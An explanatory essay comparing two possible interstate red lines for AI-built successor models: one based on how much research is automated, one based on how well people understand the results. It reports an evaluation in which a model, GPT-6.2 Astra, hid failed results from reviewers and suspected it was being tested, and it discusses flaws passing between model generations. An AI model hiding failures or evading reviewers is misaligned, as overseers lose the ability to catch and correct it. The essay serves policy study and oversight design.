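# Human understanding of AI-built successor systems as a red line between states

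## What a red line on AI-built successors is, and what comprehension would change

In relations between states, a red line is a limit that governments declare or agree on in advance, warning that whoever crosses it should expect a response. This deterrent response can range from a protest or sanctions to sabotage or an armed attack. Probably the best-known recent case is President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria over chemical weapons. The following year, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States, which had prepared air strikes, settled for a deal to remove the stockpile. A red line works only if other states can detect a crossing and are willing to act on it.

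Some governments and researchers now want a red line around the use of AI to build better AI. Automated AI research is the part of that work (ideas, code, experiments, analysis) that AI systems do instead of people. A successor system is a new model that earlier models largely designed, trained or tested. When each successor helps build a more capable one, the result is recursive self-improvement (RSI). *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) traces the worry about RSI to the mathematician Irving John Good, who thought an "ultraintelligent" machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scribner reserves the term for a loop that runs without human guidance, and wrote in September 2026 that nobody had reached that point. Others also use the term for a loop that still includes people, and in that sense RSI is already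 under way.

A state that wants to draw a red line on AI-built successors has to choose what to measure. It could use an automation criterion, which measures how much of the research runs without people, or a comprehension criterion, which measures how well the responsible people understand what the automated research has produced. The same laboratory can pass one and fail the other. Knowing how companies make a model helps explain why.

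### How laboratories make a model, and which parts AI now does

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts with a research idea. Someone suspects that a different mix of training text, or a new way of rewarding correct reasoning, will give a better model, and tests the idea on small, cheap models first. Engineers write the code that prepares the data and spreads the work over many thousands of chips. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it predicts a piece of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This goes on for weeks or months, and further rounds of training then reward the model for useful answers and finished tasks. Staff evaluate the model's abilities and dangers, and executives decide whether to release it.

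Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so a team can understand its training method completely and still not know in any detail what the finished model has learned. A red line based on understanding a successor system would have to specify whether that means understanding the method or the model.

AI now contributes to most of these steps, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. An OpenAI employee whom Scribner cites says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them and correcting much of their own work.

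The most detailed recent figures come from a letter sent to the British prime minister on 29 November 2026 by the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Citing the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that for each day OpenAI's researchers work, they now direct on average almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish nearly half of these research tasks, which take several hours each, without human help. On Anthropic's internal platform, about 30,000 agents work at the same time. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before as a result.

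*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same letter that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Scribner adds that AI collaborates on 90 percent of the company's work. A treaty would therefore have to define whether it counts work that AI leads or work that AI collaborates on before it could set any percentage. Scribner also mentions critics who say the milestone has more to do with automated coding than with imminent runaway AI.

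The evaluation step is where people would expect to find out what the earlier steps produced. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and, in Faisal's account, found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 85 percent of runs, it suspected that somebody was examining it. Researchers who learn what a new training method does from an AI's write-up are relying on systems that behave this way.

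### Two laboratories

Imagine two laboratories. Laboratory A automates 95 percent of its research, with agents coming up with most of the ideas, writing the code and running the experiments. But its staff can explain what every change to the next model does, why it helps, and when they would expect it to fail.

Laboratory B automates only 40 percent of the work. Most of the automated work is routine, but it includes a training method that an agent found after thousands of trials. Models trained with this method do better on every test B has. B uses it even though nobody there can explain why it works.

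A red line at 50 percent automation would catch laboratory A, which is at 95 percent, but not B, which is at 40, whereas a comprehension criterion would catch B but not A. If a rival is worried about B, changing the percentage doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch B also catches A. If the rival is worried about how fast A can move, a stricter standard of understanding doesn't help either, because B would fail any standard that A fails. A laboratory that automates nearly everything and understands little of it would cross the line under either criterion.

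| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | 95% | 40% |
| Can staff explain every change? | Yes | No, one training method is opaque |
| Automation line at 50% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Comprehension line | Not crossed | Crossed |

B is a worry because a method nobody can explain may do things nobody has tested for. Scribner describes research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data, so a fault might persist over several generations. B's staff would see the better test scores but have little idea where to look for such a fault.

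A is worrying because of its speed. Its staff may understand each step and still build a very powerful system long before any other state has had time to respond. This sort of concern is behind the 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects. A 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists focuses instead on human oversight, and would bar AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. Faisal says that de Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister there is no known way to ensure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that would apply to A's models as much as to B's.

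It is unclear whether a laboratory like A could exist, and the OpenAI figure gives a rough sense of the difficulty. A researcher who directs six agent-days of work per day, and does nothing else, has about 80 minutes to understand what each agent did in eight hours. That may be enough, since following work usually takes less time than producing it. But the ratio rose about twelvefold within a year, and another rise of that size would leave the researcher under seven minutes per agent. Unless the agents' work became much easier to explain, A's staff could no longer explain all of it.

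### Where governments stood at the start of December 2026

No state has adopted either criterion. Over the autumn of 2026, however, a good many leaders committed themselves in public to something nearby.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, is the broadest text. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list published that day did not include the United States and China, where the leading laboratories are, or Britain and France. The statement remained open for others to join.

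The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

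That last idea is the closest the text comes to a red line, but it is a mild one, because crossing it would only lead to a meeting. The signatories also did not specify the thresholds. A capability threshold differs from one based on automation or comprehension because it measures what a finished model can do, regardless of who built it or how well they understood it. OpenAI already uses roughly this type of threshold for itself. According to ai-monitor, the company has placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, the first time it has officially given a model that rating. A capability threshold might apply to both A and B, or neither, depending on how capable their models turned out to be.

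Campaigners wanted the leaders to be more specific. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, responded to the Call by asking for immediate limits on companies' use of recursive self-improvement (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). A few days earlier, during the UN General Assembly, three other organisations had urged limits in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

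Meanwhile, officials from the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, held exchanges on AI just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the governments announced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

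At the Trump-Xi summit, Xi said that AI development should stay "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts in the article doubted that much would follow, since both countries treat AI as a field of economic and military competition. Within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

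Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether that round took place as a formal session. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The direct channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident.

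A third summit did take place, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi again wanted it kept under human control.

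The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers the use of AI, not research, but it shows how little "involved" requires. An officer who approves a machine's plan without understanding it is involved, and so is a researcher at Laboratory B who signs off on the opaque training method.

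Britain was not on the September list, but on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails for other governments to agree on. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

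The institute's letter, which Burnham had asked it to publish that afternoon, explains some of the urgency. De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee them. In a passage that Faisal quotes, they wrote that AI systems could take over more of the development work just as people were getting worse at monitoring those systems. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Their evidence on pace included the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone, which had been doubling every eight months and by February was doubling in under five, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.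 The strongest models since then have improved faster still.

Burnham's office came closer than any other government to naming the two criteria, automation and comprehension, but it did not separate them. Its warning of a moment when AI development might involve "little or no human at all" is about automation. Its description of AI improving itself "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control" is partly about comprehension. Laboratory A fits the first description fairly well but does not fit the second at all.

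The September signatories, Xi and Burnham all use the phrase "human control", but none of them has said how to measure it or attached a penalty to losing it. The "line in the sand" is therefore, for now, a statement of principle with no deterrent behind it. The AI Security Institute may make the first attempt at something more exact. It is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are also due to meet.

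## The case for measuring how much research is automated

The best-known argument for an automation criterion comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats AI as a security problem between great powers. The paper argues that states will try to stop one another from starting an "intelligence recursion", which it defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

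Much of their worry is about pace. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the speed of a person. A company running 10,000 copies of it could, in theory, do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

A rival has reason to fear the recursion whether or not the state running it keeps control. If the state loses control, the resulting AI endangers everyone. If it keeps control, it may end up with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with weapons that nobody else can match. For example, AI might locate hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, so a rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our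 Best Option* that such promises from the United States would not reassure Russia.

So the rival would rather disable the project early. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The responses they list escalate from spying on developers to covertly sabotaging training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, and that they do not advocate bombing data centres.

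One reason to make the recursion the trigger, rather than superintelligence itself, is that by the time superintelligence exists, it may be too late to sabotage anything. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) comes earlier, but people use the term in so many ways that no government could tell when a rival had reached it. A recursion is an activity, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that threatening to sabotage it in particular would push a determined rival towards less risky ways of developing AI. David Abecassis, one of their critics, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could draw earlier lines if the recursion turned out to be too late.

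### An automation trigger with oversight mixed in

Read literally, "fully autonomous" is an automation criterion set at 100 percent, and Hendrycks and his co-authors explicitly exclude today's AI-assisted research. But they also appeal to oversight when they explain what is wrong with a recursion. They write that the loop might accelerate "beyond human comprehension and oversight", and that stopping capabilities from outrunning the safeguards would require "meaningful human inspection", which would slow the recursion greatly. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe a recursion as a time when AI systems would have broad licence to design their successors and "human oversight would be minimal".

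*Superintelligence Strategy* ends by accepting one kind of recursion. If relations between states improved, several of them could jointly supervise a slow recursion, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. A supervised recursion and a secret one might score the same on any count of automated work, yet only the secret one would justify sabotage. So full automation can't be the paper's only objection.

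A defender of the automation criterion could say that heavy automation and lost oversight nearly always go together, because inspection takes human time and a laboratory that automates everything to go faster is unlikely to spend that time. The degree of automation would then be a proxy for lost oversight as well as a warning about speed. This proxy works as long as few laboratories resemble B from the earlier example, which automates only 40 percent of its research and still can't explain one of its training methods.

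AI companies' own staff combine the two worries in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their fear is partly about understanding, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", so that its speed could be adjusted.

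### Counting automated work

States need a unit of measurement to enforce an automation criterion. The research group Epoch AI has a scale that grades how involved AI is in a task. Anthropic used it to report that AI leads 26 percent of the work and performs at the lower grade of "collaborates" or above on over 90 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

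Anthropic's automated share of research is already most of the way up the scale at the lower grade. At the higher grade it is climbing quickly, and neither 30, 50 nor 80 percent is a natural place to stop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's AI, leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. If that is roughly right, a line set at half and a line set near the top would be crossed about six months apart, less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

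A laboratory can also easily change the percentage of its tasks that AI leads without changing how anyone works. Suppose it has 1,000 research tasks and AI leads 260 of them, or 26 percent. If managers split each of the other 740 tasks in two, AI leads 260 out of 1,740, or 15 percent. An agreement would need rules on what counts as one task, and inspectors who could tell when a laboratory had got around them.

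Money, chips and staff are harder to relabel. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including some that concern oversight and some that track automation through a company's ordinary accounts. If AI agents are taking over research, the company should be using a larger share of its computing to run models internally. Spending on computing should also grow relative to salaries in the research budget, and the number of human researchers may fall. A list of the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval would show how much authority the company has handed over.

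Each of these measures can mislead. A company might cut staff because it is short of money, or spend more on chips because it is training a bigger model. Chan and his co-authors recommend using the measures together, since none tracks automation perfectly. But they think outsiders could start estimating headcount and computing use from public sources, and that governments could collect more sensitive figures in confidence. This makes the automation criterion attractive to a state trying to watch a rival.

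### What the companies' own thresholds measure

The leading companies already set internal thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, which specify when a model needs stronger safeguards. None of the three thresholds described here is expressed as a percentage.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than extra computing or some other input.

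OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI has now assigned this level to GPT-6.2 Astra. "Critical" means fully automated research, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and the other is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

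All three companies define the line at least partly by how automation affects the pace of progress. This measure is closer to what a rival state fears than the share of tasks automated is, but it is hard to apply, as Anthropic's experience in the second half of 2026 shows.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

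METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks the company had already met it.

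That disagreement is over a threshold the company set for itself, and crossing it triggers safeguards. If crossing it instead triggered a cyberattack on a data centre, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would matter much more, and each side would have a strong motive to round in its own favour.

### How well automation predicts speed

There is a simple argument for expecting research to speed up as more of it is automated. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Laboratory B, at 40 percent automation, could go at most 1.7 times as fast. Laboratory A could go 20 times as fast at 95 percent automation and 100 times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the danger is in the last few percent, which is a reason for Hendrycks and his co-authors to put their line at full autonomy.

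Real laboratories don't follow this arithmetic. It implies that with AI leading 26 percent of the work, Anthropic's research should be at most 1.35 times as fast, but the best outside estimate of its progress is higher.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

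The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends quite heavily on how METR does the analysis. Alternative choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

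METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of the exercise. He describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic, mentions METR's close ties to the industry, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for the data analysis.

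Google DeepMind, meanwhile, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Bodkin and colleagues note that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, says AI writes 75 percent or more of its new code. Both companies would have crossed a red line set at 75 percent of code, although only one of them appears to have sped up much. The comparison is rough, since Google DeepMind was reporting on itself and code is only one part of research. Still, a rival that judged how much time it had left by the share of AI-written code could be badly wrong about at least one of the two.

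Part of the explanation may be that research needs more than labour. Cotra works through what a doubling of progress at Anthropic would require. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so that

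*rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)*

If the amount of computing stayed fixed, researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much work (the square of 2 to 3). New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the figure today is perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

All of this is very uncertain, as Cotra says herself. But if she is even roughly right, a laboratory could multiply its research labour several times over while its overall pace changed only modestly. A slow-moving index would therefore not prove that little research had been automated.

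A red line at the intelligence recursion could also come too late. A state that waits until its rival's research is fully autonomous may find that the rival has been pulling ahead for a year with people still nominally in charge. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) faulted the company's argument on the same grounds, for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

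### Limiting computing and time instead

If the share of work that is automated is hard to measure and a poor guide to speed, states could limit things that are easier to observe. Some recent proposals for slowing AI do this. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, Lifland and colleagues (2026) would cap the computing power that companies may use for research into new capabilities and make them wait before using a new model for AI research.

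The waiting period directly limits how quickly AI models can build their successors. If no model could work on its successor until three months after it was finished, a laboratory could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its agents were. Staff and outside evaluators would also have three months to study each model before it influenced the next. Nobody would have to decide what percentage of the work AI did, but inspectors would need to know when each model was finished and which models the company's agents were running on, which is not easy if the company keeps its best models to itself.

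A cap on research computing would work even if AI labour became almost free, since agents would still need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, cutting experiment compute to a tenth cancels out a tenfold increase in labour. In practice, the cut might offset much less of that increase, because researchers short of chips would look for experiments that need less compute. A cap might have to keep getting tighter to have the same effect.

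Amodei, who said in 2026 that progress was faster mainly because AI could build the next generation, has proposed capability checkpoints, which would tie the pace of development to what the models can do. Testers can run a checkpoint on a finished model without reconstructing how the company made it. Checkpoints would also catch a laboratory that became dangerous by using large amounts of computing power, with very little automated research.

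The most restrictive of these plans is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence for now, published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation in any training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. The treaty would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Unlike the limit on computation, the ban on research has no numerical threshold, so the parties would have to argue about which projects were dangerous, much as they would about which tasks AI "leads".

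None of these limits is strictly an automation criterion. A compute cap, for example, applies even to a laboratory staffed entirely by people, and a fully automated one could comply with it. But the limits serve the same purpose, which is to stop one state from outrunning another, and anyone who favours an automation line mainly out of concern about speed has good reason to prefer them.

### Is a rough line good enough?

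Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Yet the researchers were sceptical about defining effective red lines. One said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". The sample is small, but the Google DeepMind case is a fairly good example of this problem. The share of code written by AI is very concrete, but on its own it is little help in judging whether an explosion is near.

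Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These may be better questions than where to draw the line on a single scale. A percentage of research automated could give equal weight to an agent that fixes bugs in training code and one that decides what the next model will learn, though few people would want to treat them the same.

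Hendrycks and Khoja think it is a mistake to demand a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also use imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not deter anyone, but they expect regular talks between states to make a vague line clearer over time.

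Supporters of an automation criterion can also argue that a rough limit that states can measure is better than an exact one that nobody can. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful because a camera can check it, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed. This is a good argument for counting chips or months, but a weaker one for measuring the share of research that AI leads or the resulting acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks inside a cooperative company and still could not rule out an acceleration factor of either 1.3 or 3, and a hostile government would have far less access.

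Supporters of a red line based on human understanding can also argue that a vague line is workable. If a court can decide whether a driver took reasonable care, a panel of experts might be able to decide whether a research team has a reasonable understanding of its own training method.

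## The case for measuring how well people understand the results

The comprehension criterion grew out of attempts to define human approval. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met for two days in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the most serious risks from AI. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The scientists also presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

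IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should be able to do. One is copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The others are seeking undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and consistently misleading its designers or regulators about any of these dangers. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, adds that developers should demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

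The Beijing statement does not define approval, so Laboratory B could comply just by approving its opaque training method and having its own staff start the training run. The statement's red line on deception is closer to a comprehension criterion, because it concerns what the designers believe. But it applies only when the AI causes the misunderstanding, and B's staff would misunderstand their method even if every agent were honest.

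The more recent *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) has a similar gap. Participants issued it in July at the end of an assembly on AI and nuclear weapons, and it says that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if needed, halt it. A laboratory with a reliable off switch could meet this condition even if nobody there knew when to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseers need both the understanding to see that they should act and enough control to do it.

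### From approval to understanding

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) returned to the Beijing line a year later and found that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. It makes four recommendations for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems and assures their safety, even when AI does much of this work.
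- Use robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.
- Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from the accelerated research.
- Protect critical AI software from theft by outsiders, staff or AI systems.

The recommendation treats understanding as more than knowing the facts. A researcher may know that a model passed its safety test, for instance, without realising that the agent that wrote the test left out the hard cases. But the paper describes its thresholds as tools for communication that should not trigger action automatically, so it does not propose a red line.

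Asking whether a human reviewer knows enough has some legal precedent. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators do not let a company avoid this rule with a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Newer laws on AI may be less demanding in practice. The Harvard-based JOLT Digest criticises the EU's AI Act and a Californian proposal for requiring a human overseer while presuming that this person has the necessary technical insight.

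### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

How much does an overseer need to understand? Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding that a person in a particular role must keep in order to do three things:

- **Verify.** The person can look for contradictions and unsupported steps in the AI's work, and does not accept an answer because it sounds right.
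- **Reconstruct.** When something goes wrong, the person can rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an AI summary.
- **Recognise the limits.** The person notices when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stops the work or passes it to someone else.

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for failing at another. For example, a researcher might be excellent at spotting errors in an agent's report but not know how to repair the experiment.

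Below the threshold, Lin and his co-authors say, oversight becomes "empty", meaning that the person still clicks "approve" but can no longer govern the system. They expect this to happen quite suddenly. As people delegate more, they get less practice at constructing solutions themselves, but the work keeps looking fine because the AI fills the gaps. Then something unusual happens and nobody can work out which assumption failed. A more reliable AI may make this worse, because rare failures give people little practice and little warning.

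The threshold does not limit automation. A software engineer can forget the syntax of a programming language and still meet it if they can explain what must always be true in the program, how it might fail and why its designers built it that way. Lin and his co-authors would test this without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking the engineer to diagnose it. If the people in a role can't meet the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, change the role or move the responsibility to someone who can, rather than keep a person there just to take the blame.

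*Position* bases this argument on decades of research into automation, but reports no experiment of its own that finds the threshold or demonstrates a sudden collapse. If understanding declines gradually, a red line based on it would be about as arbitrary as one at 50 percent automation. There is better evidence that understanding declines at all. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without making them significantly more efficient on average. Experienced researchers working on familiar systems might lose less understanding.

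Lin and his co-authors say that their threshold is not a regulatory proposal. Bodkin and colleagues bring it closer to one with comprehension audits, in which independent examiners question a team about its work and can halt the project if the team can't explain it.

### How errors become uncorrectable

The main argument for a comprehension criterion is that people need to understand a change to catch mistakes that tests miss. Suppose an agent changes how a laboratory rewards its next model during training, and a researcher approves the change without understanding it. The researcher has only the test scores and the agent's write-up to go on, so this kind of approval, which Bodkin and colleagues call "meaningless", catches nothing that the tests would have missed.

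Asking the agent for a better explanation may not help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that an advanced AI could tell people highly believable lies tailored to what each person can understand. That was speculation then, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since hidden failed results from reviewers in the AI Security Institute's tests.

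If the change contains a flaw, training builds it into the successor's weights. An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can rewrite the faulty line, but Bodkin and his co-authors point out that people may not be able to detect a flaw in a trained model, and that removing one can mean training the model again, which is expensive.

The successor then does the next round of research, writing training code, designing tests and reviewing other agents' work. If its flaw is a tendency to favour raising test scores over making a model honest, that tendency would influence both the design of the next model and the tests meant to reveal the flaw. The staff also understand less than they did a generation earlier, because more of the new work builds on earlier work they never understood.

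Some simple arithmetic shows why a loss of understanding could matter more than any single mistake. If people have a chance *p* of finding an inherited flaw in each generation of models, the chance that it survives *n* generations is

*(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

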